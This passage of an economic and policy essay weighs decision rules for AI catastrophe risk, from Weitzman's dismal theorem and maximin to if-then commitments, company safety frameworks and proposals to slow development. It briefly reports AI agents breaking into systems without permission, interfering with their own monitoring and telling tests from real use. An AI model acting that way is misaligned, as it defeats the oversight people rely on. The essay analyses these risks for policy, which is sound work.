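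One old suggestion is to treat every outcome as equally likely. Light mitigation then loses $33.7 trillion on average and heavy mitigation $17.8 trillion. But if someone divided "no harm" into 50 ways for things to go well, the chance of severe harm would fall to 1 in 52, and light mitigation would have the lower average loss. Sunstein calls the rule essentially arbitrary.

### The dismal theorem

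The table assumes that the harm cannot exceed $100 trillion. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Martin Weitzman (2009) examined cost-benefit analysis when nobody can set such a limit. He listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen other threats that might be as bad as climate change at their worst. Taken literally, his "dismal theorem" implies that society should give up nearly everything it has to reduce the danger slightly.

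The theorem depends on three assumptions. First, people must estimate how widely outcomes vary using a limited number of observations, which include few or no extreme cases. Second, they know of no upper limit to the damage. Third, the value of each remaining dollar grows without limit as people's consumption approaches zero.

The first assumption produces the fat tail. Even if outcomes follow a bell curve, an analyst who doesn't know its width must allow for the chance that it is much wider than the data suggest. Averaging over the possible widths gives a distribution in which probability falls much more slowly as outcomes become more extreme. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes it as thin as a bell curve's.

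*Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) uses a simpler model to show how the expected loss can then grow without limit. Its fat-tailed distribution gives a 4.6 percent chance that people end up with less than a tenth of their present consumption, and a 0.2 percent chance of less than a hundredth. An extra dollar is worth 100 times as much as today to someone with a tenth of today's consumption, and 10,000 times as much to someone with a hundredth. From the first level to the second, the probability falls by a factor of about 22 while the value of a dollar rises by a factor of 100. Each further tenfold drop in consumption adds more than four times as much to the expected value of a dollar as the one before, so the total grows without limit.

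More generally, suppose the chance of consumption falling below a share $c$ of today's level is $c^a$, and an extra dollar is then worth $c^{-\eta}$ times as much as today. The expected value of an extra dollar is

$$\int_0^1 c^{-\eta}\, a\, c^{a-1}\, dc$$

which is finite only if $a$ is greater than $\eta$. In Pindyck's example, $a$ is 4/3 and $\eta$ is 2, so it is infinite.

One way to avoid the infinity is to assume that beyond some loss, an extra dollar stops becoming more valuable. The table, calculated from Pindyck's formulas, shows how much the result depends on where that cut-off is. It compares the fat tail with a thin one that gives almost the same chance, about 10 percent, of losing more than 82 percent of consumption.

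| Loss of consumption at the cut-off | Expected value of an extra dollar, thin tail | Expected value of an extra dollar, fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | $10.40 | $7.90 |
| 91% | $12.70 | $12.80 |
| 95% | $13.00 | $20.80 |
| 99% | $13.00 | $63.10 |
| No cut-off | $13.00 | Infinite |

The cut-off hardly matters past 90 percent if the tail is thin. With a fat tail, moving the cut-off from a 91 to a 99 percent loss makes protection about five times as valuable, and nobody has observed a global loss in that range.

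Weitzman handled the infinity by assuming a minimum level of consumption below which civilisation ends. The minimum depends on $\lambda$, the value of survival as a multiple of present consumption. If $\eta$ is 2 and a life-ending catastrophe has probability $q$, the share of consumption worth giving up to prevent it is

$$w = \frac{q\lambda}{1 + q\lambda}$$

In Weitzman's example, $q$ is 0.5 percent and $\lambda$ is 1,000, which makes it worth giving up 83 percent of consumption. The share falls to 33 percent if $\lambda$ is 100, which is roughly right for an individual life, and rises to 98 percent if $\lambda$ is 10,000. Weitzman thought we could at best know $\lambda$ to within about a factor of ten.

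The assumption about limited observations fits an AI takeover well, since nobody has observed one. The assumption of unlimited damage fits less well, because a takeover cannot kill more than the 8 billion people alive. This makes the loss finite, unless someone also counts an unlimited number of future people, but the amount worth paying to prevent it still depends on a value nobody can measure.

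### Nordhaus and Pindyck reply

William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected that Weitzman's assumption about the value of a dollar has absurd results. Under that assumption, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might wipe out all consumption, even if the chance of an impact is 1 in $10^{20}$ or far smaller. Nordhaus thought it more realistic to treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

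He also pointed out that the theorem does not include any policy. If no policy could stop the largest asteroids, the damage they would do is irrelevant to how much to spend. This is a strong objection to using the theorem for AI, because no expected loss from superintelligence, however large, can justify paying for research that would have no effect on what a superintelligent system does.

Nordhaus's historical evidence is less convincing. He studied falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and estimated how quickly larger falls become rarer. He took an exponent of 3 as representative and concluded that the theorem holds only if $\eta$ is at least 4, which is higher than economists normally find. But he seems to have confused two exponents that differ by one. His estimates correspond to $a$ in the formula above, so an $a$ of 3 requires an $\eta$ of only 3. For falls of more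 than 70 percent, his estimate of $a$ is 2.36, and Pindyck puts the usual range of $\eta$ at 1.5 to 4. So the historical record doesn't rule out the theorem, though the most extreme cases all come from Liberia and are weak evidence about AI.

Pindyck accepted that the tail might be fat but denied that this settles the policy. As the table shows, protection is worth more under the thin tail if the cut-off is below a loss of about 91 percent, because the thin tail makes moderately large losses more likely. He also noted that climate change competes for funding with nuclear terrorism, pandemics and other dangers. If each of 12 possible catastrophes seemed to justify spending 10 percent of GDP, the total would be 120 percent. An argument that justifies almost unlimited spending on AI would justify the same for several other threats, and society can't afford them all.

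In his reply to Nordhaus and Pindyck, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its technicalities. This is reasonable. Both critics show that the infinite result depends on an implausible assumption, but they also urge careful attention to extreme outcomes. Pindyck wrote that if a near-existential threat is "not totally improbable" and people can reduce it, they should act without waiting for a debate about tails.

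The invented decision cuts off losses at $100 trillion. If severe harm could reach $1,000 trillion, heavy mitigation would be worth its cost at a probability of 0.2 percent instead of 2 percent. The dismal theorem supports heavy mitigation on weak evidence only if the worst losses are close to unlimited and mitigation would prevent some of them.

### The precautionary principle

Governments have often dealt with uncertain dangers by appealing to the precautionary principle. Its weak form, which they agreed to in the Rio Declaration of 1992, is that when damage might be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. This answers people who want proof that AI is dangerous before they regulate it. But it allows heavy mitigation without requiring it, since someone still has to show that the measures are cost-effective.

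The strong form of the precautionary principle requires precautions even if nobody has established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. A group of environmentalists adopted it in the Wingspread Declaration of 1998. In the hypothetical decision, the strong form favours heavy mitigation, because AI developers cannot prove that their systems will do no severe harm.

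In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), Sunstein objects that precautions carry risks too. A regulator who keeps a drug off the market for more testing may protect some patients and let others die for lack of it. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. The cost of regulation can also make people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein cites disputed estimates that every $7 million to $50 million of regulatory costs leads to one death. By these estimates, the $1 trillion programme could kill between 20,000 and 143,000 people. That is far fewer than the 5 million it would save if the harm were severe, but someone who forbids every action that might kill people cannot use that comparison to justify the programme.

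For AI, the more serious possibility is that mitigation delays something useful. Suppose AI would do no harm, but heavy mitigation delays a medical treatment that would have prevented 12 million deaths. Heavy mitigation then loses $121 trillion and light mitigation loses nothing. Because each option might now allow millions of deaths, the strong precautionary principle forbids both and gives no guidance on which to choose.

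### Choosing the least bad worst case

The maximin rule is more precise. It selects the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In the original table, the worst outcome is a loss of $51 trillion under heavy mitigation and $100 trillion under light mitigation, so the rule favours heavy mitigation however unlikely severe harm may be.

The philosopher John Rawls, who used the rule in his theory of justice, thought it made sense only when people cannot assign reliable probabilities, care very little about gains beyond the outcome the rule guarantees, and could hardly accept the possible outcomes of the other options. Stephen Gardiner later used these conditions to defend a limited precautionary principle, and added that the threat has to be realistic. In his example, one option leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea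 of the probabilities would be foolhardy to risk being shot for an extra $50.

The $1 trillion programme comes fairly close to meeting Rawls's conditions, because it costs about 1 percent of one year's world output, spread over ten years. A long pause in AI development is further from meeting them, because it might delay medicine and economic growth that many people care a great deal about. Sunstein accepts that this is often a problem. He thinks eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

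He also considers the objection that only someone infinitely afraid of risk would follow maximin. He thinks the objection fails when the probabilities are truly unknown, because it assumes that people have probabilities to ignore. But he thinks such ignorance is rare. Even a rough range changes the decision. If experts agreed that the chance of severe harm was below 0.1 percent, the invented programme would fail an expected-loss test, but maximin would still favour it.

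For regulators who can't assign probabilities, Sunstein suggests asking how much worse one worst case is than the other, and how much people lose by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology might bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. Regulators following maximin would ban it, which makes little sense if a country can easily bear the loss. The rule makes the most sense when one worst case is far worse than the other and people lose relatively little by avoiding it. In an earlier article, *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein also warned against overlooking "miracles", which are unlikely but extraordinarily good outcomes.

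He nevertheless concludes that strong measures against a possible AI catastrophe are reasonable when its probability is unknown and waiting would be imprudent. If people end up taking too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it." That is a weak answer to his own objection that a society that follows maximin for every imaginable catastrophe could have no resources left for the dangers that are very likely to happen.

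### Minimizing regret

The minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, avoids some of this. Regret is how much more an option costs than the best option would have cost, given what happened. In the original table, light mitigation has a regret of $49 trillion if the harm is severe, while heavy mitigation has a regret of at most $1 trillion. The rule is to choose the option with the smaller maximum regret, which is again heavy mitigation.

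The rules lead to different choices if the example changes in either of two ways. In the first, heavy mitigation still costs $1 trillion but removes only 1.5 percent of the harm. If the harm is severe, society loses $99.5 trillion with heavy mitigation and $100 trillion without it. In the second, heavy mitigation halves the harm as before but might delay the medical treatment.

| Rule | Original example | Mitigation hardly works | Mitigation might delay a treatment |
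|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected loss | Heavy if severe harm is likelier than 1–2% | Heavy only if severe harm is likelier than about 66% | Heavy only if severe harm is at least 2.5 times as likely as the delay |
| All outcomes equally likely | Heavy | Light | Light |
| Strong precautionary principle | Heavy | Heavy | Forbids both |
| Least bad worst case | Heavy | Heavy | Light |
| Least regret | Heavy | Light | Light |

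Maximin, the strong precautionary principle and the regret rule can all justify heavy mitigation without an estimate of probability. The first two also justify measures that barely work, whereas the regret rule requires evidence that the harm the mitigation prevents in the worst case is greater than what it could waste in the best case. None of the three favours heavy mitigation if its own dangers are as bad as the ones it prevents.

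A company could also change the regret rule's recommendation just by proposing an option that nobody should accept. Suppose the company adds a reckless third option to the original table. This option gains $60 trillion if AI turns out harmless but loses $10 trillion if the harm is moderate and $200 trillion if it is severe. Its maximum regret is $149 trillion, so the rule rejects it. But its possible gain raises the maximum regret of light mitigation to $60 trillion and of heavy mitigation to $61 trillion, so the rule now favours light mitigation.

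### Tiny chances of vast harm

Maximin and minimax regret ignore probabilities, so their result is the same whether the chance of severe harm is 1 in 10 or 1 in a trillion. This is why Gardiner excludes unrealistic threats. Comparing expected losses uses probabilities, but a large enough loss can still decide the comparison, however small its probability.

Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's Mugging" in 2007. Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) turned it into a dialogue in which a mugger asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises a huge reward in return. Pascal doubts that the mugger will pay, so the mugger promises more. Jeffrey Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022) continues the story after Pascal has accepted an offer of 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life. If Pascal thinks the chance of getting them is 1 in 10 quadrillion, the offer is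 worth 100 happy days on average, which is more than most people would want for a wallet. But handing it over seems absurd, because anyone could exploit Pascal by promising ever larger rewards.

Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* presents a version of Pascal's mugging that doesn't involve magic. A stranger in a pub asks for a pint, arguing that everyday actions have a tiny chance of affecting humanity's survival. If the future could contain $10^{16}$ lives, as Bostrom has supposed, and buying the pint raises the chance of survival by 1 in $10^{14}$, it saves 100 lives in expectation. Some arguments for reducing existential risk use similar numbers.

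*In defence of fanaticism*, by the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, defends the strange conclusion that people should prefer a tiny chance of a sufficiently vast good to a certain but modest one. This preference is called "fanaticism". Riley Harris's *Summary* of the paper gives the example of someone with £1,500 to donate. One charity would probably save a life with mosquito nets. Another wants to simulate brains on computers so that valuable lives can continue indefinitely, which is probably physically impossible. A fanatic would choose the simulations if their possible value was large enough.

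Wilkinson's main argument for fanaticism is that the alternatives are worse. Suppose someone always accepts a 0.1 percent cut in the probability of success in return for ten times as many lives saved. Each trade looks attractive, but after 20,000 trades the chance of saving anyone is about 2 in a billion. To avoid fanaticism, the person has to refuse one of the trades, even though it is no less attractive than the others.

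People could instead cap how much total value can count. But then extra lives might count for less if more good lives had already existed, so a choice about AI today could depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson has since defended a version of this argument against two critics.

Another response is to ignore all probabilities below some threshold, but people can then dismiss a risk by dividing it into small enough parts. If a 1 percent risk consists of 100,000 separate routes to disaster, each with a chance of 1 in 10 million, someone who ignores anything below 1 in a million would ignore the whole risk.

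Wilkinson shows that rejecting fanaticism has unwelcome consequences, but this doesn't make tiny probabilities useful for policy. A minute chance that spending on AI safety prevents extinction counts for a lot, but so does a minute chance that it causes extinction, perhaps by helping a careless developer build powerful AI sooner. When both probabilities are guesses around 1 in $10^{14}$, nobody can tell which is larger, so the expected value of the spending could be enormously positive or negative.

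### Thorstad's objection to the vast numbers

David Thorstad, who also criticised Ord's estimate for pandemics, thinks calculations like Bostrom's greatly overstate the benefit of reducing existential risk. In *High Risk, Low Reward*, he points out that people who survive this century's dangers still have to survive those of the next. If humanity faces the same risk of extinction $r$ in every century, and each century it survives has value $v$, the expected value of the future is

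$$V = v\,\frac{1-r}{r}$$

Reducing this century's risk by a fraction $f$ raises $V$ by $fv$. Eliminating this century's risk is therefore worth only one century of human life, whether the risk is high or low.

If the risk is 10 percent in every century, the expected future is only nine centuries, not the 10 million Bostrom supposed. At a billion lives per century, lowering this century's risk from 10 to 9 percent saves 100 million lives in expectation, a millionth of the $10^{14}$ in Bostrom's calculation. People who are very pessimistic about the dangers to humanity therefore have less reason to expect an enormous future.

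The expected number of lives saved becomes vast again if the present is unusually dangerous and later centuries are much safer. If the risk fell to one in a million per century after this one, the expected future would be about a million centuries, and the same reduction would save about $10^{13}$ lives. Some people expect such a fall because a well-controlled superintelligence could protect humanity from other threats. Thorstad thinks they need much better evidence that risk will fall so far and stay low. His argument seriously weakens any case for mitigation that depends mainly on the distant future, but has little effect on a case based on the people alive today.

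### When AI risk stops being a mugging

The mugging is absurd partly because the probability would stay negligible no matter how many people handed over their wallets. The EA Forum wiki entry *Pascal's mugging* compares work on existential risks to voting instead. One vote might have a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election, but millions of votes together do decide it. Similarly, one safety researcher may have almost no chance of preventing a catastrophe even if the whole field has a good chance.

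The relevant probability is therefore the one for the whole programme, and a useful test is whether the programme would be worth its cost if only people alive today counted. Counting only Americans, Jones's $1 trillion is worth spending if it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.03 percentage points. A programme that removes a tenth of the risk meets that threshold if the risk is at least 0.3 percent. If a government counts all 8 billion people, the same programme is worth its cost at a risk of 1 in 8,000.

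If the risk is above 0.3 percent, paying for the programme is much like paying for any other expensive safety measure. If it is below 1 in 8,000, only the value of future generations could justify the programme, and the argument starts to resemble Pascal's mugging. These thresholds depend on how well the programme works, and both would be ten times higher if it removed only a hundredth of the risk.

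In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2050 at 1.1 percent, which is above both thresholds. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.03 percent, or about 1 in 3,300, exceeds only the threshold that counts foreign lives. Their one-in-a-million estimate for 2030 is below both, though they also badly underestimated how fast AI would improve. Even one in a million is 10 billion times Pascal's 1 in 10 quadrillion.

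Very low estimates need good evidence too. Someone who thinks the risk is either zero or 1 percent would have to be almost 99 percent sure that it is zero for the average to fall below 1 in 8,000. This reasoning works only if there is some positive reason to take the 1 percent seriously. In the Pascal's mugging thought experiment, Pascal has only the mugger's word, but AI agents have already broken into systems without permission and interfered with their own monitoring.

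## Whether to pay for mitigation now or when warning signs appear

Incidents like these add to the evidence every few months, so a government that can't tell how likely a disaster is could wait until it knows more. Waiting avoids paying for safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. But some harms are irreversible, and some safeguards take years to build. Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI improves faster than evidence about its risks arrives, so policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. They don't say which mistake is worse. That depends on how much harm comes before the warning, how long the safeguard takes to build, and whether anyone would recognise the warning.

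### What it is worth to be able to wait

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a new kind of AI is dangerous. If it is, it will do $30 billion of damage in the first year and $170 billion in the second. A safeguard costs $20 billion and prevents all further damage once it is in place. After one year, everyone will know whether the AI is dangerous.

Doing nothing has an expected loss of $40 billion, and building the safeguard now costs $20 billion, so an ordinary cost-benefit test favours building it. But waiting a year is better still. Its expected loss is $10 billion, because there is an 80 percent chance that the government never has to pay and a 20 percent chance that society loses $30 billion and the government then spends $20 billion. The $10 billion saved by waiting instead of building now is the *option value*, the value of keeping a decision open until more is known.

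The result changes if the safeguard takes a year to build. A government that starts now is still unprotected for the first year, and one that waits for the warning finishes too late to prevent any damage. A third choice is to spend $2 billion now on design and testing, so that the safeguard can start working as soon as the danger is confirmed.

| Expected loss | Safeguard works at once | Safeguard takes a year to build |
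|---|---|---|
| Build now | $20 billion | $26 billion |
| Wait for the warning | $10 billion | $40 billion |
| Prepare now, build after the warning | $12 billion | $12 billion |

Preparing is never much worse than the best choice, and it is by far the best if the safeguard is slow to build.

Waiting also loses its advantage if too much of the damage comes early. If a safeguard works at once, building it now is better when the first year's damage would exceed $80 billion. Damage from fraud would probably stay below such a limit, but damage from the first engineered pandemic might not.

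The warning also has to be reliable. If the AI is dangerous but people miss the warning one time in three, perhaps because they blame the first year's damage on something else, waiting costs as much as building now. Missed warnings are a serious problem for AI. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

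### Learning from time and learning from use

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied a similar choice in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their economic model, a new technology raises productivity but might cause a disaster, and industries that have adopted it may be unable to go back. Each year without a disaster is some evidence of safety. If $p$ is the initial probability that the technology is dangerous, and a dangerous technology causes a disaster at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year, then after $t$ quiet years the probability is

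$$p_t = \frac{p\,e^{-\lambda t}}{p\,e^{-\lambda t} + 1 - p}$$

If $p$ is 20 percent and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the probability falls to 8.4 percent after two years and 3.3 percent after four. Acemoglu and Lensman find that society should therefore adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster. If the damage from a disaster grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Companies left to themselves adopt too fast, because they don't bear all the damage.

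In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans shows that whether to delay adoption depends on how regulators learn about harms. If problems appear only when people use AI, a country that delays adoption learns very little from the delay. Faster adoption can then be better because it reveals problems sooner, especially if people can stop using the technology once they find them.

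Gans's argument works well for harms that are common and reversible. A bank can give an AI adviser to 1 percent of its customers, count the complaints, and withdraw it after limited damage. The argument works badly for pathogens, because a single user in a small trial could start an epidemic. It works even worse for an AI takeover, because developers would have no chance to apply what they learned. For those harms, developers have to learn from controlled tests and small failures.

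### If-then commitments

An *if-then commitment* is one way to prepare early without paying the full cost up front. A developer or regulator names a dangerous capability in advance and promises that specified safeguards will be in place if an AI model reaches it. In an example from Karnofsky's companion paper for the Carnegie Endowment, the trigger is a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction. The safeguards must reliably stop users from getting that advice. They must also make it highly unlikely that terrorists could steal the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone with the weights could remove the other protections.

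The last part is a promise to delay. A developer that can't yet provide the safeguards should not release or store such a model, which probably means pausing development when the trigger is close.

Testing for the trigger is difficult because nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would ask amateurs to make and release a real weapon with the model's help. Evaluators instead use harmless substitutes, or written questions that are much easier than the whole task. A model that fails easy questions is probably far from the trigger, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky's paper therefore recommends a buffer, so that safeguards come into force when tests suggest the capability is near. He also wants developers to design the hardest tests they can practically run, and to assume a strong possibility that a model has the capability if it does well even on those.

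Such a commitment is attractive because people can support it without agreeing on how soon the danger will arrive. Someone who expects the danger next year expects to need safeguards then, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects to pay only for tests. But the commitment is easiest to keep while models are far from the trigger. When a model gets close, the safeguards become expensive and the company has a reason to reconsider.

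Karnofsky reserves these commitments for safeguards that are costly or slow to prepare. If quick, cheap measures would remove most of a risk, he would take them as soon as it seemed even somewhat plausible. The arithmetic supports him. A measure that costs $C$ and prevents a share $f$ of a harm $H$ is worth buying if the probability of the harm is above

$$p^* = \frac{C}{fH}$$

A measure that would prevent half of a $100 billion harm is worth $50 million if the probability of the harm is above 0.1 percent, but worth $5 billion only if it is above 10 percent. Cheap measures still need some evidence that they work, because the break-even probability $p^*$ rises without limit as $f$, the fraction of the harm prevented, approaches zero.

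### How three companies choose their triggers

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all have frameworks of this kind, but they have chosen different categories and different triggers.

| Framework | Categories with thresholds | Basis of the trigger | Left out or without a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | What the model can do | Persuasion, nuclear and radiological weapons, long-range autonomy |
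| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research | Whether the model adds severe expected harm | Mass unemployment |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Known and novel biological and chemical weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | What the model can do, and how much people rely on it | Cyberattacks |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have treated manipulation differently, which shows how much these choices depend on judgement. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework in April 2025 and now handles it through other rules, such as limits on using its products for political campaigning. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework five months later. OpenAI's framework focuses on sudden or irreversible harms, so gradual social harm is hard to include in it. None of the three has a threshold for mass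 unemployment.

OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model with High capability, and also during development if the model has Critical capability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted in 2025 that the company had not yet specified its response to Critical capabilities. This gap mattered when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a new model, because the model was close to the threshold and part of the plan for responding was missing.

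Anthropic has weakened its promise to delay. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. That is a reasonable description of the competitive problem. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead, which is when a delay would hurt it least.

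The threshold for automated research also shows that a trigger can depend on a forecast. One way to reach it is for AI research to double the rate of progress. If models would normally improve in a year by the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power, doubling the rate would mean two such increases in a year, or 81-fold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing of November 10 in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall progress. Acting on the forecast is sensible if the safeguards take months to build.

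Outside reviewers find it hard to hold companies to these frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best-scoring company on each criterion would score 54 percent, so companies could improve a lot without new science. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing, and all of them scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. The scores cover frameworks written before Anthropic's 2026 revision, and a company may act more carefully than its framework requires.

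Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds, measured by a shared method that outsiders could audit. Companies could set stricter rules for themselves. For misuse, the minimum would depend on how much expected harm a model adds when released in a given way. OpenAI's High threshold for cyber and Google DeepMind's describe roughly the same harm, so a common rule for cyber looks feasible. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have no equivalent to OpenAI's Critical threshold, and there is too little evidence on biological weapons to set a numerical threshold for them. If someone could enforce it, even a rough common rule would reduce the competitive pressure that Anthropic gives as its reason for weakening its promise. But an auditor might mistake the assumptions behind the cyber estimate for measurements.

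### Safeguards before proof: biology in 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter "ASL-3" protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold for help with weapons, though it had not established this. Similarly, in July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having High biological capability, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

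Much of the burden came from classifiers, AI systems that screen requests and answers for dangerous material. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that a test version added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run Anthropic's model and refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary requests, about one in 260. In January 2026 Anthropic described a newer version that added about 1 percent to computing and refused about one harmless request in 2,000. Acting early gave engineers a reason to make the safeguard more efficient, and they might not have done so if they had waited for proof.

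It is much less clear what the safeguards prevented. The trial with 153 novices suggests that they prevented few novice attacks at the time, but it could not rule out useful help from AI and did not test trained biologists. By September 2026, Anthropic had judged that its best model could help people make known weapons, and the safeguards were by then ready and much cheaper.

The classifiers still inconvenience legitimate users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says they will continue to block some harmless or borderline requests, because the company wants a wider safety margin while it improves them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that organisations doing beneficial work in biology or cybersecurity can apply for a version with fewer restrictions. A well-known laboratory can probably get through this process more easily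 than a student or a small clinic.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic made a more expensive decision in April 2026, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of a leap in its hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access to the model to find and fix flaws in their software, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits. No threshold required this decision. Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic's policy had stopped mentioning a cyber threshold two months earlier, after a previous version had left it undecided.

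The company gave up revenue from selling its best model to everyone, and security teams outside the programme went without a tool that could have helped them. In return, defenders got time to fix the flaws the model had found. When Anthropic announced the restriction, it said that more than 99 percent of them were still unpatched. Releasing the model then would have let attackers use it to look for the same flaws.

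Later evidence partly supported the decision. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. On June 9, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

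The restriction therefore lasted about two months in its original form. Anterola and colleagues calculate that unrestricted access would have added $68 billion a year in cyber damage, which is about $11 billion over two months. That is probably too high, since criminals need time to adopt a new tool and the $68 billion depends heavily on assumptions. But preventing even a tenth of that damage, about $1 billion, would be a substantial benefit from a temporary measure. Keeping the model private for years would have been much harder to justify, because rivals were building similar ones.

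### Whether to slow development

Restricting one model gives defenders more time to prepare for that model, while slowing the whole industry would give them more time to prepare for every category of risk, but with much greater drawbacks. According to Quartz, Anthropic called in June 2026 for a mechanism that would let leading developers and governments slow or pause development together. It wanted the world to have the option of slowing down if necessary.

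By September, Amodei was arguing that the slowdown should begin. He thinks the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Current models misbehave in ways worth studying, and he believes one or two extra years before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also called for a slowdown, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*.

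Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, opposes halting AI development, arguing that a halt is infeasible and would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work.

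Six weeks is short compared with the one or two years Amodei hopes for, and the delay may have cost the company little. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news. The delay is useful mainly because it shows that a leading company can slow down a little without waiting for its rivals. This somewhat weakens the argument Anthropic gave in February for not promising to pause alone, though a delay of a year would be a much harder test.

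Some critics doubt that AI progress is about to accelerate. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Giansiracusa says the growing share of code written by AI shows that it is helpful, and sees no real cause for concern. If the critics are right, there would be time for evidence to appear without a slowdown. Anthropic said in November that it expects the rate of progress to double, which counts against their view, but this is the company's own forecast.

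The strongest argument against delay is that people die while they wait for the benefits. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. It considers only people alive today, and supposes that superintelligence could cure ageing. If people now have about 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if superintelligence cured ageing, building it would raise their life expectancy even if it had a 97 percent chance of killing everyone.

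That comparison is between building superintelligence now and never building it. The choice about timing is more like the pause in Jones's model, since a delay gives up only a little of the benefit and may lower the risk. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, a one-year delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Suppose a year of safety research removes a fifth of the risk. If the risk is 10 percent, the delay saves 160 million lives in expectation, more than the 60 million lost by waiting. If the risk is 1 percent, it saves only 16 million, so it does more harm than good.

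Delay leads to far fewer deaths under less optimistic assumptions about medicine. If superintelligence would have prevented only a tenth of deaths in its first year, the delay results in 6 million deaths and is worthwhile in both cases. Counting future generations, as Bostrom did in 2013, strengthens the case for delay further. The two papers reach different conclusions largely because they count different people.

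Under many assumptions, Bostrom's 2026 paper recommends moving quickly until superintelligence is within reach, then pausing briefly before using it fully. This resembles Amodei's view that safety research achieves most when researchers have advanced models to study. The paper also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. For example, if careful companies stopped for a year while careless ones continued, people could lose a year of medical progress and end up with a more dangerous system.
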